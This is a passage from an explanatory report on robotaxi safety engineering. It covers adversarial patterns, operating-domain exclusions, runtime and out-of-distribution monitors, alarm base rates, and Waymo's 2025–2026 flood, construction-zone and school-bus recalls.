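A designer can often exclude a strange image because it is very unlikely to appear, but not if somebody wants it to appear. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a specially designed patch in a street scene that makes a network miss a stop sign. That exact pattern would practically never occur on a street by chance, but once somebody sticks it up at a junction, every passing car will encounter it. If 1 per cent of the one-city company's 10,000 weekly trips pass that junction, its cars will encounter the pattern about 100 times in the first week. Years of driving logs without such a pattern would not help predict this.

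The company therefore can't exclude deliberate patterns by estimating a rate. It has to consider what an attacker could do, how much it would cost and who would have a reason to do it. It can exclude only what is physically impossible, and even then it needs care, because an attacker who can't move the sun can still point a bright lamp at the camera.

The pixel limit is more useful if an attacker can alter the data between the camera and the detector, because the attacker could make tiny coordinated changes that sensor noise never produces. Riccio and Tonella therefore consider tests with such changes more relevant to security than to ordinary performance. But the limit doesn't cover stickers, because a sticker changes a small part of the image by far more than 8 levels. The company needs a separate requirement for stickers, such as correct detection when the scene contains any pattern up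 to a certain size.

The human yardstick covers stickers in principle, since a person still recognises a stop sign beside a colourful patch. But Hu and colleagues' test picks changes at random and averages the results, so it would almost never include the pattern an attacker would choose. The company therefore has to search for the worst pattern. Abrecht and colleagues mention two defences against the patterns it finds: including them in the training data and combining different kinds of sensor. A printed pattern that hides a pedestrian from the camera usually leaves the lidar's distance measurements unchanged, so an attacker would have to deceive both sensors.

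## What should the vehicle do when an excluded situation occurs?

A taxi may still encounter a situation that its operating domain excludes, such as a cloudburst or a parachutist. What it should do then depends on why the company excluded the situation.

### The duty that comes with each exclusion

When the company excludes a situation by restriction, it promises to keep its cars out of that situation. It therefore needs a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the car is still in conditions it was designed for. It also needs a fallback, such as pulling over, for when a car enters the excluded situation anyway.

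The fallback has to begin before the car reaches the limit. Suppose the rain rate rises by 0.5 mm per hour each minute, and a taxi needs two minutes to reach a safe place to stop. If it starts looking for one at the limit of 2.5 mm per hour, it will park in rain of 3.5 mm per hour. To stop within the limit, it has to start at 1.5 mm per hour. This margin reduces service, because some taxis will park in rain that never reaches 2.5 mm per hour.

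Excluding a situation as improbable involves no such promise, and the car usually has no parameter to monitor. It needs a general response that limits harm without recognising the object, such as braking for anything solid in its path. Suppose a parachutist lands 15 m ahead of a taxi travelling at 50 km/h. If the taxi reacts in 0.3 seconds and brakes like the careful driver in the UN model, it still hits the person, but at about 34 km/h and with less than half its initial kinetic energy. The taxi needs radar or lidar for this, because a camera detector that doesn't recognise the person may produce no detection.

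A car needs no response to a situation that really is impossible, but the company may be wrong about what is impossible, so the car needs an alarm that reports any observation contradicting the company's claim. Suppose the company has claimed that nobody can get onto a fenced carriageway, and a car detects a person there. The car should brake as it would for anyone else and send the recording to the engineers. Its software must never discard the detection because of the claim. Uber's software had a similar flaw in Tempe, where it gave assumptions about where road users go more weight than what its sensors recorded.

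Many of these alarms will come from faults. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) mentions a program that calculates the temperature in Celsius while the rest of the system expects Fahrenheit. A mild 20 °C would then register as 20 °F, which is about −7 °C. If the company has ruled out frost in August, such a reading in that month will set off the alarm and alert the engineers to the unit error, though the claim about frost is still true.

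### Checking conditions against the written boundary

One kind of monitor compares measured conditions with the operating domain specification. In the taxi, it would work in three steps:

1. It reads each parameter from a source other than the pedestrian detector. It might take the road type from satellite positioning and a map, the sun's height from the clock, and the rainfall from a sensor on the windscreen.
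2. It checks the values against the limits and constraints in the specification.
3. If a value is outside its limit or about to cross it, the monitor starts the fallback.

Engineers can verify a monitor like this in the traditional way because it consists of rules, but it can only check what the vehicle measures. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built one for a network that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. The written domain required clear daylight without fog or rain. It also required the aircraft to be inside a cone-shaped approach region in front of the runway, between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away, with limits on its angle of approach and its tilt. The dataset recorded the aircraft's position and tilt but not the weather, so the monitor checked only the cone and would have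 accepted an aircraft in the right place in thick fog.

### Checking whether an input resembles the training data

The other kind of monitor looks for out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike the training data. Dario and colleagues used a simple version:

1. They calculated four numbers for every training image: its brightness, the strength of its colours, the variety of its pixel values and the amount of edges in it.
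2. They fitted a statistical distribution to each of the four.
3. They marked the extreme ends of each distribution, for example the outermost 1 per cent, as unfamiliar.
4. During operation, the monitor calculates the same numbers for each new image and rejects the image if any of them is in an unfamiliar range.

If each of the four ranges leaves out 1 per cent of the training images, the monitor will reject up to 4 per cent of images similar to those it was trained on. It will also miss many unfamiliar things. A wheelchair user in ordinary daylight, for example, hardly changes an image's brightness or number of edges. Detecting new content requires interpreting the image, which is much harder.

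Training data can also extend beyond the operating domain. In the runway dataset, 64 per cent of the 12,212 training images were inside the cone. Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training. Otherwise, the monitor would have learned to treat landings outside the domain as familiar.

### A foreign sign and a rare local one

Hodge and colleagues explain the difference between the two boundaries using a traffic sign detector developed for the European market. Its operating domain excludes Chinese signs but includes rare European ones, which the detector may not have learned if only a few training images contain them. Both kinds of sign are unfamiliar, so a monitor that only measures how closely an image resembles the training data may raise the same alarm for both.

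If the car stops at every such alarm, the company is treating a situation the car must handle as a reason to stop. Suppose 500 taxis a day pass a rare sign on one street in the taxi company's city, and each one stops there. A dispatcher would soon route the taxis around that street, and the sign would then be excluded by restriction although nobody had decided to exclude it.

The company can avoid this by combining the two checks:

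| | Input resembles the training data | Input doesn't resemble it |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions inside the domain | Drive normally | Drive more cautiously and save the recording for training |
| Conditions outside the domain | Start the fallback | Start the fallback |

For an unfamiliar-looking person, driving cautiously could mean slowing down and assuming the shape may move into the road. The company should also count unnecessary stops in its tests. Otherwise, a detector that has never learned to recognise wheelchair users could get a perfect score because its monitor stops the car whenever one appears.

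Hodge and colleagues add a third case, in which the training data covers a sign well but the network still fails to learn it, for instance because of poor training settings. Neither monitor will detect this, because the sign is inside the domain and resembles the training data. Some monitors therefore check the network's internal values. Dario and colleagues recorded the values in the last layer of their network whenever it correctly detected a runway in the training data, and their monitor rejects a detection if its values fall outside the recorded ranges. The monitor checks rectangles that the network has drawn, so it is of little use when a detector misses a person completely.

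### How often is an alarm right?

Suppose one scene in 100,000 is outside the taxi's operating domain. The monitor detects 99 per cent of these scenes and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of the others. In ten million scenes, it detects 99 of the 100 that are outside the domain and raises 99,999 false alarms in the other 9,999,900. Only 99 of the 100,098 alarms are correct, or about one in a thousand.

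The general formula is

P(outside, given an alarm) = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

where r is the share of scenes outside the domain, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate.

If a scene lasts ten seconds, a 20-minute trip has 120 scenes and an average of 1.2 false alarms. A taxi that pulled over for each one would be useless. Reviewing the alarms afterwards would also take a lot of time. At 10,000 trips a week, the company would get about 12,000 alarms. If each took 30 seconds to review, reviewers would spend 100 hours a week to find about 12 real cases.

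Better detection would hardly help. Even if the system detected every excluded situation, only one alarm in a thousand would be correct. To make half of the alarms correct, the company would have to reduce false alarms from one scene in 100 to about one in 100,000.

The vehicle could instead require two monitors to agree. If their errors were independent, both would raise a false alarm in one scene in 10,000, and about one in 11 of their joint alarms would be correct. But a drop of water on the lens can cause errors in both monitors if they use the same camera, so the second should use a different sensor.

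Other information can make an alarm more credible. Suppose the excluded situation is a flooded lane, and flooded lanes appear in one of every 100 scenes during heavy rain. In 10,000 of these scenes, the same monitor finds 99 of the 100 flooded lanes and raises 99 false alarms, so half of its alarms are correct. The car can therefore respond more strongly to an apparent flood in heavy rain than on a dry day.

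The response should also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. If one alarm in a thousand is right, stopping makes sense only if driving on in an excluded scene is about a thousand times as harmful as an unnecessary stop. Slowing down a little does much less harm, so the car can do that at the first alarm and stop only if another sensor confirms the alarm. Stops can be harmful too, especially when many cars stop at once, as in San Francisco's power cut of December 2025.

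The formula also shows why an impossibility alarm should alert engineers rather than trigger the brakes. If the situation is impossible, as claimed, r is zero and every alarm is false.

### Results for runway detection

Dario and colleagues tested their monitors on 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. They counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway, drew an extra rectangle, or drew one that didn't overlap the runway closely enough. The table gives their results per 1,000 images, and the last column is calculated from the others.

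| Monitor | Wrong images rejected | Correct images rejected | Wrong images accepted | Share of accepted images that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 202 | 20.2% |
| Written boundary | 46 | 159 | 156 | 19.6% |
| Resemblance to training data | 41 | 150 | 161 | 19.9% |
| Network's internal values | 40 | 66 | 162 | 18.1% |
| All three | 97 | 311 | 105 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors reject 41 per cent of all images and almost half of the errors. Rejecting the same share of images at random would have removed 41 per cent of the errors. The monitor of internal values picks out errors best, and the other two do only slightly better than chance.

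Even so, the boundary monitor still has value, because its task is to enforce the domain whether or not the network works outside it. The test was also strict. It required an overlap of 70 per cent, where 50 per cent is more usual, and it evaluated each image separately, while a real landing system could combine many.

The researchers then degraded the images with fog, noise, blur and excess brightness. The results below are for the monitor that checks resemblance:

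| Change to the images | Network wrong | Images rejected | Wrong images accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, strongest level | 29% | 95% | 1% |
| Noise, weakest level | 32% | Almost 100% | 0% |
| Frosted blur, middle level | 39% | 19% | 33% |

The monitor let almost no errors through in fog and noise because it rejected nearly everything, including many images the network read correctly. With frosted blur, it missed most errors, probably because the blur changed the monitor's four numbers too little.

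Dario and colleagues accept a high rejection rate for such images because they are rare in practice. That argument works for landings if fog is outside the domain, but not for a taxi company that has promised to drive in fog, since the monitor would stop the cars in conditions they have to handle. The researchers conclude that all their monitors still reject too many good images for use in safety-critical systems.

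### Language models as monitors

A boundary monitor must measure every parameter, and building separate detectors for smoke, hail, faded markings and hundreds of other conditions takes a lot of work. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could detect these conditions without special training. If so, engineers could add a condition by describing it in words.

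One study collected ten photographs for each of 232 conditions, including signs, road markings and types of weather, and measured how often a model named the condition each photograph was chosen to show. GPT-4o was correct for 40 per cent of the photographs when it received all the conditions in one list. The best method raised this to 73 per cent by splitting the question into five, each addressed to an imaginary expert in one area, such as weather, with instructions to reason step by step. Asking the model to check its own answers reduced the figure to 36 per cent.

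Gemini 2.5 Pro also reached 73 per cent with the best method. For weather alone, it recognised 69 per cent, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised 77 per cent despite doing worse overall. The company would therefore have to test a model on the conditions that matter in its own domain.

Even the best models missed more than a quarter of the conditions, although the photographs were clear and mostly taken by day. Ünal and colleagues consider this not good enough for a monitor in a car, where a missed condition could let the system drive when it shouldn't. They recommend using the models outside the car, for tasks such as checking a route in advance, where people can correct the mistakes. The tested models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better.

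This test didn't measure false alarms, but a second one did, using a public dataset of street images with fewer and more familiar types of object. Gemini found 98 per cent of the objects, but 29 per cent of its reports were wrong. GPT-4o found 92 per cent, with 18 per cent of its reports wrong. Ünal and colleagues point out that a false report can trigger an unnecessary fallback, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

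### Waymo's flood recall

Waymo's experience with floods in 2026 is an example of a company relying on a restriction before it has the ability that would make the restriction unnecessary. Waymo described the first incident in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), a form that manufacturers file for each recall.

The empty taxi that drove into floodwater in San Antonio on 20 April had slowed down after detecting water it might not be able to cross. The road had a speed limit of 40 mph. The water swept the car into a creek, according to The Next Web. Transport Topics reports that nobody was hurt.

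The perception system had detected the water. The fault was in what the car did next, so more training images of floods would not necessarily have helped.

On the same day, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive. Four days later, its safety board decided to recall 3,791 vehicles with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems. Waymo owned all of them and had already applied the interim remedy.

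Waymo's interim remedy added weather-related controls and changed the cars' maps. Both measures narrowed the operating domain by excluding conditions with a higher risk of floods on faster roads. Neither gave the car a new ability, such as stopping for water it had detected. Waymo was still developing the final remedy, and NHTSA's reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), told the company to describe the final remedy in an amended report.

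The restriction failed within a month. On 20 May, more than 2 inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo taxi got stuck on a flooded road. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that the flooding had begun before the National Weather Service issued a flash flood advisory. It added that these alerts were only one input to its weather monitoring. The other inputs also failed to keep the car off the flooded road.

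Accounts of the incident differ on where the car stopped. Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026) reports that the car drove on the flooded road and got stuck. In a statement quoted by Quartz (2026), Waymo said that it "encountered a flooded road and stopped". The difference matters because only a car that stops before the water has the ability that was missing in San Antonio. Crews had to recover this car, which suggests that it stopped in the water.

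The fallback can also lead a car into the excluded situation. A customer told AJC that her taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull into a flooded church car park for safety. A place that is safe to stop in dry weather may be the lowest point in the street.

Waymo then halted service in five cities, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, and said it was working on further software updates for flooded roads. Service in Atlanta resumed after a week. According to a later AJC (2026) article, Waymo said only one car there had needed recovery and "a handful" of others had been temporarily held up.

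The three measures protect against different floods. A weather limit works if the rain comes with enough warning, and a map restriction works on roads known to flood. Only a car that stops for water can deal with a burst water main on a dry day. AJC asked Waymo how its cars would respond to such a flood, and the company didn't answer.

### Closed freeway lanes

In June 2026, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive into freeway construction zones at speed. This time the company also added abilities, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the order of events:

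| Date | Event | Effect on the domain or the car's abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it deals with closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
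| 16 June | New software begins to reach the cars | The cars recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards and slow down in them |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume | The domain widens again |

The Bay Area cars failed partly because their software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. As with the flood, a better detector alone would not have solved the problem. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned construction zones in advance, but this helps little when a road crew closes a lane without notice.

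The new software didn't end the problem. In November, California barred Waymo from freeways after more of its cars entered construction zones. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the state's regulator called them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo stopped driving on freeways nationwide and filed a new recall, for which it had no remedy yet. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries.

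On the same day, Waymo filed another recall that concerned people directing traffic. In one collision, a taxi had followed an officer's directions until something temporarily hid the officer. A police officer directing traffic at a junction is a rare but required situation, so Waymo couldn't respond by keeping its cars away from junctions and changed the software.

### Moving a situation to another class

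Hodge and colleagues write that a system must record any evidence that would invalidate its safety case, and that the company needs a plan for responding to alarms. The plan should cover immediate action, an assessment of the impact and a correction. If the report contradicts the reason for an exclusion, the correction has to include a new class for the situation:

| Present class | What the field report shows | What the company does |
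|---|---|---|
| Impossible | One confirmed case | Withdraws the claim, then estimates a rate or requires the ability |
| Excluded by improbability | More cases than the estimated rate allows | Estimates the rate again and requires the ability if the risk is too high |
| Excluded by restriction | The situation reaches cars despite the limit | Tightens the limit at once and develops the ability |
| Rare but required | The car fails | Restricts the domain until it has corrected and tested the car |

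If the company restricts the domain after each failure, as in the last row, and never lifts the restrictions, its list of required situations will shrink to those the detector already handles. Each temporary restriction should therefore have a date and a test the car has to pass before the company lifts the restriction. The company can't restrict the domain to avoid some situations, such as wheelchair users crossing the street, without giving up the service.

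For situations excluded as improbable, the company should decide in advance how many reports would make it doubt its estimate of how often they occur. Suppose it expects 0.1 cases of one such situation a year across its fleet. If that rate is right, the chance of at least one case in a given year is 9.5 per cent, and the chance of two or more is 0.5 per cent. A company with 100 such exclusions should expect about ten of them to produce a case each year even if every estimate is correct. A single report is therefore reason to examine the case, but not to doubt the estimate unless a second follows in the same year.

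A lack of reports does not make an improbable situation impossible, and the monitor may also be missing cases. With the figures in the alarm calculation, the one-city company's monitor would miss about one excluded scene every eight weeks, among almost ten million others. Reviewers would be very unlikely to find it by watching random recordings, and would do better to start with complaints, sudden braking, requests for remote help and disagreements between sensors. They could also use the reports that the UN rules will require.

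Field reports can also show whether a correction worked, if the company compares their number with the time and distance driven. In September 2025, a Waymo taxi slowed to 5 mph for a stopped school bus and then drove on while the bus's stop sign was still out. Waymo found the event through its own monitoring, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, and updated the software that November. A year later, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the update had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after it, according to the agency's statement quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

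Those incidents prove that the update didn't solve the problem completely, but it may still have helped. The faulty software had been in use for only 11 weeks, compared with about a year for its replacement. The fleet had also grown. Waymo's recall for April's flood defect covered 3,791 vehicles, and its November recalls covered 4,488 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). If there had been five incidents in the 11 weeks and ten in the following year, two thirds would have come after the update, even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. To find out whether the update helped, investigators need the number of stopped school buses that the cars encountered in each period.
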